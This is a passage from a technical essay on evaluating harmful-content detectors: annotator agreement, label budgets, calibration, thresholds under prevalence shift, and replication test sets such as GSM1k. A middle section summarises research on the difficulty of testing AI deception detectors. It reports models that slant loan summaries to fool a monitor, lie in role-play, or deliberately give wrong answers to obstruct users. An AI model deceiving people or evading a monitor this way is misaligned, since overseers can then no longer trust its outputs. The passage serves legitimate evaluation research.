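| 40 of 200 | 32 | 92% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 8 of 200 | 0 | 92% | 92.3% | −0.04 |

In the second row, the annotators never agree that a reply is harmful. The 92% comes entirely from harmless ones.

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and many recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and depends less on prevalence. The two coefficients can differ widely. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, and their answers gave a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical benchmark in Bangla, had 90.4% agreement, a kappa of −0.011 and an AC1 of 0.894. It attributes the low kappa to the paradox but concedes that the agreement can't be distinguished from chance. That concession deserves more weight than the AC1, because the raters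 had no common view of which question-answer pairs were bad. Each rejected 5% of the pairs, and the published figures imply that both rejected the same pair only about 0.2% of the time, as would be expected by chance. The coefficients alone don't show this, which is a good reason to publish the full table of counts, as *BanTMedQA* does.

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, either. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) distinguishes reliability, meaning that annotators apply a scheme consistently, from validity, meaning that the scheme captures what it should. Agreement can be high because the guidelines are oversimplified, or because tight deadlines push everyone towards the same superficial judgement. If two annotators follow a rule that treats all medical advice as harmful, they make the same errors, and the 4% estimate above no longer holds.

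### More items or more annotators

An evaluator with a budget for 600 labels could put three on each of 200 replies or one on each of 600. Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is best for finding the better of two classifiers on a two-class task, once the budget is large enough. They conjecture that this is also true for small budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception.

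If each label is correct with probability q, the measured gap is 2q − 1 times the true gap. A majority vote of three labels is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³. For q = 80%, voting raises label accuracy to 89.6% and increases the measured gap by 32%. Using the same labels to cover three times as many items, with one label each, divides the standard error by √3, which helps as much as a 73% larger gap would. Three-way voting never increases the gap by more than 50%, so adding items is better at every q.

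The result assumes that label errors don't favour the worse classifier and that unlabelled items cost little. It also applies only to deciding which classifier is better. Voting has a clear advantage when the score itself matters. It cuts a 5% label error rate to 0.7%, so a model that is right 95% of the time scores 94.3% instead of 90.5%. An operator who needs to know a detector's sensitivity therefore has a reason to pay for repeated labels.

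The evaluator may also want to know whether a model reproduces the whole spread of human opinion. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated the choice of how many labels to collect per item, using distributions fitted to five sets of human labels. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, and model B's distribution contained 30% random noise. The table gives the smallest total number of labels a test needed to tell the models apart, and the number of labels per item that worked best with that total.

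| Data | Accuracy against majority label | Match to spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 labels, 1 per item | 250 labels, 40 per item |
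| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 labels, 100 per item | 250 labels, 240 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. That is right for measuring the spread of opinion, but one or two raters per item worked best for measuring accuracy on four of the five datasets.

A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), complicates this finding by resampling real labels and keeping track of who gave them. Most annotators label many items, so one strict annotator affects all of their items. On the toxic comments, which the same people had labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed for an accuracy comparison rose from 500 to 2,500. One label per item was still best there, but on DICES the comparison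 needed 5,000 labels, at 40 per item. Part of the conflict with Dorner and Hardt may arise because both simulations draw as many answers from each model as from people. Extra answers therefore also make the models' own majority answer more stable, whereas Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer.

Other experiments also disagree on whether to collect more labels per item or label more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how a panel will label emotions, spreading labels across items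 beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested, significantly at 14 of them. For ordinary right-or-wrong scores, a sensible default is to collect one label per item, divide the work among many annotators, and collect several labels on a small random sample to measure disagreement.

### When the right label is in doubt

In the cases so far, each item had a correct label that annotators sometimes missed, but for some categories nobody is sure what the correct label is. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this is true of strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They think the field lacks examples that can be confidently labelled deceptive or honest, which are needed to test a detector.

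One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without considering what they think, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries alone don't show whether this was a plan to fool the monitor or a habit acquired in training. To get evidence either way, testers would have to change the situation, for example what the model is told about the monitor, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

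Another doubt arises because researchers often elicit lies by giving a model a fictional role, and the model may be writing fiction rather than lying. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as fiction would. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use, the larger and newer models mostly answered no. The researchers acknowledge that the question is leading, and a model may not assess realism unless asked.

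A prompt can also change what the model believes, which would make a false statement honest. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that this helps predict its behaviour. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and later told it to stop role-playing. It usually kept claiming to be Qwen. When the prompt used MASK's characters or said "pretend", Gemini returned to its usual identity after the same request. They conclude that the plain prompt probably changed its belief. Gemini may instead have been obeying the system prompt, but that doesn't easily explain why it responded differently to the two kinds of prompt.

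Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but insufficient:

- **Detecting known falsehoods instead of deception.** These are easier to produce, but the evaluator still has to establish what the model believes and whether fiction counts. The approach would also miss deception by true statements, such as a loan summary that is accurate but slanted.
- **Taking labels from the model's written reasoning.** A stated plan to deceive is clear evidence, and they considered this sound for the models of 2025. But unstated deception would get the label "honest", and a detector could succeed just by picking up the stated plan.
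- **Training a known false belief into a model.** This sometimes works, but checking that the model holds the belief raises the original problem again.
- **Studying deception in real tasks.** Actions reveal more than conversation does, and they are optimistic about this route. The behaviour also has more possible explanations, though, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.
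- **Hoping that detectors trained on simple cases generalise.** They may. Testing detectors across existing datasets can't confirm it if none of the datasets contains confirmed strategic deception.

They also propose a test that needs no label for each statement. Two equally capable players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. The detector might only recognise which role a player has, so it would have to help in other games too. This seems the most promising of their ideas because a win rate is easy to measure. But it would only show that the detector is useful in games, and the deception that worries them most happens elsewhere.

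### Whether a labelling rule fits a second source

A labelling rule that works for one purpose or model can give wrong labels for another. MASK checks whether a reply contradicts one chosen fact. In one scenario, a church's AI assistant admitted that the staff knew about a rodent problem, but invented a pest-control company and claimed that the animals stayed out of the sanctuary. The chosen fact was that the staff knew, so the reply counted as honest. A detector that caught the inventions would be scored as raising a false alarm. Smith and colleagues think the rule does less harm in MASK's original use, which is comparing how often different models lie.

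They found a similar problem with an early version of another dataset, which counted a wrong answer to a dangerous question as deceptive if the model could otherwise answer it correctly. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. The rule would label that response deceptive even though it openly stated the model's intent.

The second operator in the running example can check for this by having the same annotators label replies from both chatbots, mixed together with the source hidden. Each reply should get as many labels as in the original set, since a single label and a majority vote lead to different errors. Suppose the original annotators marked 40 of the first chatbot's 200 replies harmful and the new annotators mark 52, changing 14 from harmless to harmful and 2 the other way. If both groups applied the same standard, McNemar's test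 gives only a 0.4% chance of a split at least this uneven, so the new annotators are stricter.

The same labels help explain a fall in sensitivity. Suppose the detector catches 34 of the 40 replies originally labelled harmful (85%), 36 of the 52 labelled harmful in the relabelling (69%), and 27 of 50 harmful replies from the second chatbot (54%). The drop from 85% to 69% comes from the labelling, because the replies are identical. The further drop to 54% suggests a difference in the replies, because the annotators and rules are the same, although a 15-point difference between groups this small could still be chance.

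Annotators should also be able to mark a reply as "the rules don't decide this". If they mark 2% of the first chatbot's replies this way and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the rules never mention fiction, the operator needs to revise the rules and relabel both sets before comparing scores.

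## Checking probabilities and thresholds with few labels

People tend to read a detector's score as a probability. Suppose the detector in the running example scores each reply between 0 and 1, and its 42 flags are the replies that scored at least 0.5. If the scores really are probabilities, about 80 of every 100 replies that score 0.8 should be harmful. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A detector f is perfectly calibrated if, for every score s,

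P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s

where Y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one.

Good accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls on. With a threshold of 0.5, a harmful reply counts as caught whether it scores 0.51 or 0.99. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks' probabilities became less reliable even as their classification errors fell.

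Good ranking doesn't guarantee calibration. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful reply scores higher than a random harmless one. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged but turns a correct 80% into an incorrect 40%. A calibrated classifier can also rank badly. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a set of pictures that is half dogs and half cats. A classifier that gives every picture a 50% chance of showing a dog is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the dogs from the cats.

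### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

To check calibration, an evaluator sorts the labelled items into bins by score, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of items that are positive. Here is a possible breakdown of the 200 replies:

| Score | Replies | Average score | Harmful | Harmful share | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 140 | 0.04 | 2 | 1.4% | 2.6 |
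| 0.25 to 0.5 | 18 | 0.35 | 4 | 22.2% | 12.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 12 | 0.65 | 6 | 50.0% | 15.0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 30 | 0.95 | 28 | 93.3% | 1.7 |

A reliability diagram plots the average score of each bin on the horizontal axis and the harmful share on the vertical axis. If a detector is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. All four points here lie below it, so the detector overstates the risk of harm.

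Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |ȳ_b − s̄_b|

where n_b is the number of items in bin b, ȳ_b the positive share and s̄_b the average score. For the table, this gives (140 × 2.6 + 18 × 12.8 + 12 × 15.0 + 30 × 1.7)/200, or 4.1 points. Studies of language models often apply the same formula to the model's confidence in its chosen answer, and compare that with the share of answers that are correct.

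### Why small bins inflate the error

Suppose a bin contains four replies, each with a score of 0.5 and a true 50% chance of being harmful. The detector is perfectly calibrated, but the harmful share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, so the average gap is

(2 × 50 + 8 × 25)/16 = 18.75 points

With 16 replies in the bin, the average gap is still 9.8 points, and with 100 it is 4.0. ECE uses absolute values, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. With the bins in the table, a perfectly calibrated detector would have an average ECE of about 2.9 points, so a measured ECE of 4.1 could easily be due to chance.

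Kumar and colleagues analyse a version of the error that squares the gaps. Sampling noise adds roughly 1/n per bin, so the total bias grows with the number of bins divided by the number of items. A correction from weather forecasting subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin:

Σ_b (n_b/n) · [(s̄_b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)]

For the table, the square root of the uncorrected sum is 5.8 points, and the correction reduces it to 2.6. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one.

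Using very few bins makes the error look smaller than it is, because overestimates and underestimates within a wide bin cancel out. With 15 bins, one ImageNet classifier's error appeared to be about 2 points, but the real error was at least twice that.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, compared several ways to reduce this bias on simulated data that imitated ten image classifiers. Bins with equal numbers of items gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, which often put most items in one bin. The paper also proposed a method that chooses the number of bins automatically, starting with two and adding more as long as the share of positives rises from each bin to the next. This method did best for realistic, imperfectly calibrated classifiers, while the noise correction did better for perfectly calibrated ones.

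No estimator makes up for a small test set, though. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, test sets of fewer than 500 items reliably revealed miscalibration only when it exceeded 10 points. Detecting miscalibration of 2 points took more than 10,000 items.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a risk model at a new hospital. With few patients, they usually estimate two numbers instead of a whole curve. Let p be the predicted probability and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. The calibration model is

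logit(P(Y = 1)) = γ + S · logit(p)

The slope S should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.63 and no other error, predictions of 95% and 5% should be about 86% and 14%. The intercept γ, which researchers estimate with the slope fixed at 1, should be 0. A negative intercept means that the predictions are too high on average. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) consider it defensible to report only these two numbers for a small dataset, but caution that good values for both don't guarantee a good calibration curve.

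The intercept can reveal an error that is indistinguishable from noise in the ECE. The 200 scores in the example add up to 48.2 expected harmful replies, but only 40 of the replies are harmful. If the scores were calibrated, the number of harmful replies would have a standard error of about 3.7, so the difference of 8.2 is probably not due to chance. The fitted intercept is about −0.7, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to −0.1.

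Even the calibration slope and intercept are easy to misread. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* tested a model on 160 women, 23 of whom had the condition. The slope was 0.56, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.09, so the predictions could be severely overconfident or about right. The paper interprets its intercept of −1.83 as underestimated risk, but by the usual convention it means overestimated risk. The reported ECE of 34 points also suggests overestimation. ECE on predicted risks can't exceed the average prediction plus the event rate, so an ECE that high would require an average prediction of at least about 19%, above the observed rate of 14.7%.

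### Why the number of harmful replies matters most

A labelled reply with probability p of being harmful adds p(1 − p) to the precision of the intercept (one divided by its squared standard error). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.0099 when p is 1%. Since p(1 − p) is never larger than p, the total can't exceed the expected number of harmful replies, however many harmless ones the set contains.

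This is why the medical rules of thumb count events (patients who have the outcome). In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) resampled a large dataset to test six published models, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. The running example has 40 events. At the 3.66% prevalence mentioned earlier, getting 100 would mean labelling about 2,700 randomly chosen items.

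Later work found that 100 events are often too few to check calibration. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated tests of a model that diagnoses blood clots in deep veins:

| Events | Patients | Average width of the 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| about 100 | 461 | 0.46 |
| about 200 | 922 | 0.33 |
| 531 | 2,430 | 0.20 |

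Measuring the model's ranking took far fewer events, and 85 were enough for an AUROC interval 0.1 wide. However, Snell and colleagues found that when a model gives everyone similar predictions, the interval for the slope can be wider than 1 even with about 500 events.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the sample size for each model and setting. As an example, they simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. With 100 patients per test, about 43 of whom deteriorated, the observed risk among patients with a predicted risk of 90% still ranged from about 60% to 100% between tests. They calculated that a test needed 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. At that size, the spread narrowed to between 5 and 15 percentage points over most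 of the range of predicted risks.

### Setting a threshold on a handful of replies

If scores are calibrated, an operator can set the threshold by deciding how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. An operator who considers a missed harmful reply nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag every reply with a probability of harm above 10%. If scores are miscalibrated, a threshold chosen this way leads to wrong decisions. Van Calster and colleagues describe two heart-risk models tested on two million British patients. At a 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The other model ranked patients slightly better (an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated their risk, and selected 206.

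Operators often choose a threshold by its false-alarm rate instead, which needs no calibration but needs enough harmless items. With 160 harmless replies, a target rate of 1% allows 1.6 false alarms, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest-scoring harmless replies. One false alarm in 160 is a rate of 0.6%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.02% to 3.4%.

This interval assumes that the operator fixed the threshold before seeing the replies. Choosing it from the same replies makes the measured rate too low on average. If the operator sets the threshold so that it flags only the highest-scoring harmless reply, the expected false-alarm rate on new replies is 2/161, or 1.2%, twice the measured 0.6%. The true rate has a 52% chance of exceeding the 1% target and a 17% chance of exceeding 2%. By the rule of three, an operator with a threshold fixed in advance needs about 300 new harmless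 replies with no false alarms to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

### What a flag means at another prevalence

Even a perfectly measured threshold can produce mostly false alarms on another chatbot. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value or precision, depends on the prevalence π:

PPV = (sensitivity · π)/(sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π))

The table applies this to 10,000 replies, with sensitivity fixed at 85% and specificity at 95%.

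| Prevalence | Harmful replies flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,700 | 400 | 81% |
| 3.66% | 311 | 482 | 39% |
| 1% | 85 | 495 | 15% |

A reviewer who learned on the original 200 replies to trust a flag would be wrong about six times in seven at 1% prevalence.

The scores also lose their meaning as probabilities. If prevalence changes from π to π′ and nothing else changes, the correct adjustment is to the intercept alone:

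logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π)

If a score of 80% is calibrated when 20% of replies are harmful, it corresponds to a 14% probability of harm when only 1% are. To flag only replies that are more likely harmful than not at the lower rate, the operator would have to raise the threshold on the original scores from 0.5 to 0.96.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) studied 30 medical image tasks and found that prevalence shifts harmed calibration, the choice of threshold and the reported scores. It recommends estimating the prevalence in the new setting, then using it to recalibrate and to choose the decision rule and performance measure.

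The formula is safe only when nothing but prevalence has changed. Van Calster and colleagues report a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on patients with a disease prevalence of 31% and tested in Innsbruck, where prevalence was 44%. Adjusting for the higher prevalence would have raised every prediction, but the predictions were already too high, with an intercept of −1.04.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) compared two kinds of shift for systems that accept a decision only when they are confident enough. On a set of user requests, some outside the system's scope, raising the share of out-of-scope requests to 30% reduced the precision of an unchanged threshold to 75.3%. Reweighting by the exact new prevalence restored precision to 93.5%, but the system accepted only 45.5% of cases. Reweighting could not correct for labelling shift. Recalibrating with fresh labels after a 5%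 labelling shift restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of cases accepted. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system accepted none.

### Calibration of language models under shift

Question difficulty alone can change a language model's calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how likely their answers were to be correct. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. A developer who checked only the easier questions would have concluded that the models were too cautious.

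The same study included a test in which only the difficulty varied. Models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from American life tables, so the result did not depend on a small sample of labels. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Models marketed for reasoning had an average ECE of 3.7 points across all ranges, compared with 15.0 for the others.

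For detectors of harmful content, ranking seems to carry over to new data better than calibration does. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a detector's decision was correct, then tested them on datasets left out of training. The models still ranked correct decisions above incorrect ones well, but their lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.6 points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also found that two of the strongest classifiers it tested, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable probabilities than its own detector, which had an average ECE of 8.75 points.

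A guard model's calibration on one dataset can be a poor guide to its calibration on another. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, the earlier guard-model study, reports that the ECE of Meta's detector Llama-Guard ranged from 9.0 to 68.1 points across seven sets of prompts. When WildGuard classified replies, its ECE was 9.2 points for one chatbot and 37.3 for another. Some of the difference between chatbots is probably noise, because splitting a single dataset by chatbot leaves fewer items in each part, which inflates ECE.

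Calibration sometimes holds on a new system. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studied a predictor that estimates early in a coding agent's run whether the run will succeed. The data covered 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 shared tasks, and the predictor was tested only on agents it hadn't been trained on. For pairs of these unseen agents, the median difference in calibration error was 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. But success predictions for GPT-5 mini were off by about 14 points and failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 11, even after correction for each agent's actual success rate. Neither error recurred on a second benchmark, so Cao doesn't treat them as fixed properties of those models. A low average error across agents is still weak evidence that a threshold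 will work on the next one.

### Recalibrating in the target setting

Recalibration changes the scores without retraining the detector. The simplest version adjusts only the intercept, and Platt scaling fits both the intercept and the slope. Temperature scaling, popular for neural networks, divides the log-odds by a single number T. With two classes, this is the same as using a slope of 1/T and an intercept of zero. A score of 0.5 therefore stays at 0.5, and the method can't correct for a change in prevalence.

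A correction fitted on one dataset may not help on another. The guard-model study fitted each detector's temperature on one set of prompts, XSTest, and used it everywhere. Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 20.5 to 9.4 points on XSTest, but its average on the other six sets of prompts only fell from 29.8 to 29.1. For replies, eight of nine detectors improved by between 0.5 and 3.3 points, while the best-calibrated one got worse. The study calls temperature scaling effective for replies, but that seems too strong because most of the error remained.

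More elaborate methods have similar limits. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reduced ECE from 14 to 8 points when the language of the questions changed. But when the type of mathematics data changed, one variant that did well on familiar data was worse than no recalibration. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Calibration improved on two sets of general and scientific questions, but clear errors remained.

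Labels from the target setting are therefore worth having. Van Calster and colleagues suggest using them to correct the intercept first, and doing a full refit only with relatively large samples. A few dozen labels can correct a large error in the intercept if harmful replies are fairly common. If the second chatbot's replies resembled the original 200, 50 labels would give the intercept a margin of error of about ±1.2. The true value behind a corrected probability of 50% could then be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The slope would be even less certain, so fitting it to 50 labels could easily make the probabilities less accurate.

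When 1% of replies are harmful, labeling a few dozen random replies can show that the detector's scores are too high, but not by how much. In a random sample of 60 replies, the original detector's scores would predict six or seven harmful ones in total, while the operator would probably find none or one. Finding none in 60 is still compatible with any prevalence up to about 5%.

Labelling a random sample of flagged replies is a better use of a small budget if the operator mainly wants to know how often flags are correct. If 7 of 50 flagged replies are harmful, the 95% interval for the share of correct flags runs from 7% to 26%, which rules out the original 81%. The sample gives no information about harmful replies that the detector missed.

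More labels would make the probabilities more accurate, but adjusting the intercept or a positive slope can't improve the ranking because it keeps every reply in the same order. If the detector gives dangerous instructions hidden in fiction the same score of 0.1 as thousands of harmless stories, recalibration can estimate how many of those replies are harmful, but no threshold on that score will separate the harmful replies from the harmless ones.

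## Building a second test set by the same procedure

The detector's developers could build a replication set, a new test set that follows the original procedure as closely as possible. They would choose 200 new replies from the first chatbot in the same way as before and have people label them under the same policy. Suppose the detector catches 24 of the 40 harmful replies in the new set (60%), compared with 34 of 40 in the original set (85%). A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and neither the chatbot nor the policy has changed. The developers may have tuned the detector on the old replies, or those replies may have leaked into its training data. The new replies may also differ from the old ones in a way nobody noticed.

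### Three gaps between an old score and a new one

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put these explanations into a formula. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, let D and D′ be the distributions they come from, and let A be a model's accuracy. Then

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′)

The adaptivity gap, A_S − A_D, is the advantage a model gains from its developers' exposure to the old test items. The distribution gap, A_D − A_D′, comes from differences in how people chose or labelled the items in the two sets. The sampling gap, A_D′ − A_S′, is the sampling error of the new set.

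Developers can create an adaptivity gap without training on any test items. Suppose they try 20 versions of the detector on the same 200 replies and keep the one with the highest score. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 93% and make independent errors, the best version will score about 96% by luck, but should score about 93% on new replies. With 10,000 replies, the highest score would be only about half a point too high. Bean and colleagues warn that a whole field can create this gap in good faith, because researchers keep adopting the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark.

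### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection behind the original. Two graduate students labelled them, as students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, and paid online workers to judge them in almost the same way as before.

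Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' rankings hardly changed.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
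| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Sampling error can't explain drops of this size, since 10,000 pictures give a margin of at most about one point. Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to separate the other two gaps. Newer models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if tuning had produced their high scores, their lead would have shrunk on new pictures. Instead, their lead grew. Each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new version, and each extra point on ImageNet to about 1.1.

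Recht and colleagues take these slopes as a sign that models become more robust as they become more accurate. For CIFAR-10 there is a simpler explanation: the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points when a model is near 100%. The probit scale removes this effect by converting each accuracy to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On that scale, both CIFAR-10 models in the table fell by 0.45, as they would if the new pictures were equally harder for every model. The argument against tuning still holds, because a growing adaptivity gap would make newer models fall further. But Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated all the scores by a similar amount.

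The researchers suspected that the human selection step contributed to the drop in accuracy, so they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of Flickr pictures. The versions differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who accept a picture as an example of its class. The main version imitated the original pictures' selection frequencies and averaged 73%. Model accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points when the average was 85%, and rose by 2.1 points when it was 93%. All three versions contained correctly labelled pictures, but the choice of selection frequency, which most readers would consider a technicality, changed accuracy by about 14 points.

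### How noisy matching makes a new set harder

The main version had a selection frequency of 73%, against 71% for the original pictures, so it should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it was harder, using the example of two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but in the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

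About ten workers judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on luck. The Flickr pool contained many unclear pictures, while ImageNet's creators had already removed most of theirs. A Flickr picture that seven of ten workers accepted was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same count to be an unclear picture that got lucky votes. Choosing pictures by these counts gave the new set many pictures that were less clear than they seemed.

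Using more workers per picture reduces the problem but never quite removes it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, when a set is matched with n workers per picture, a share n/(n + k) of it has the intended selection frequencies and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. The value of k depends on how widely the pool's true frequencies are spread. If k = 4, 71% of the set is as intended with ten workers per picture, and 91% with 40.

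Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the replication set was harder. Correcting for this difference and the remaining noise left 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The other 8 points came from how the new set was built. They confirmed the mechanism in the older data, where matching with five workers instead of ten increased the drop from 12 to 14 points. Anyone who matches a replication set on annotators' votes should therefore have different annotators check the match.

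### A new set of arithmetic problems

Language models learn from web text that may include the test itself, which is a more direct risk than tuning. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large training corpus and found 27.7% of MMLU's questions and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark.

GSM8k is a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and by June 2024 the best models solved over 95% of it. To find out how much of this was memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a replication set called GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Annotators saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one with that number of steps, without help from any language model. They produced 2,108 problems. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the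 team discarded those with conflicting answers, leaving 1,419. A quality audit and a final selection, which made the answers similar in size to GSM8k's, left 1,205.

Zhang and colleagues also checked that the new problems resembled the old ones. People asked to pick the new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute test, annotators solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

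Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. (Scale Labs, the research site of the company behind the study, still gives 13 points, apparently from an earlier version.) Nearly all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more (rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Even so, they had learned more than the answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

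Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from leaks. They think it more likely that strong models can solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. That is plausible, and it means that a small drop in score on the new test doesn't rule out a leak. If a model can solve 95% of new problems, memorising every old answer would raise its score on the old test by only 5 points.

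A replication study also loses the advantage of pairing, because the two sets contain different items. With about 1,200 problems in each set, the measured drop has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points for a model that solves 90%, and 3.9 points for one that solves 60%. Drops of 6 or 8 points are well outside both margins, but a 2-point drop in a single model could be due to chance.

### Retro-holdouts

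A holdout is a part of a dataset that its creators keep back for testing. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) proposed building one after a benchmark's release, then formally testing whether it could have come from the same distribution as the original. They called this a retro-holdout and made one for TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit popular falsehoods from models.

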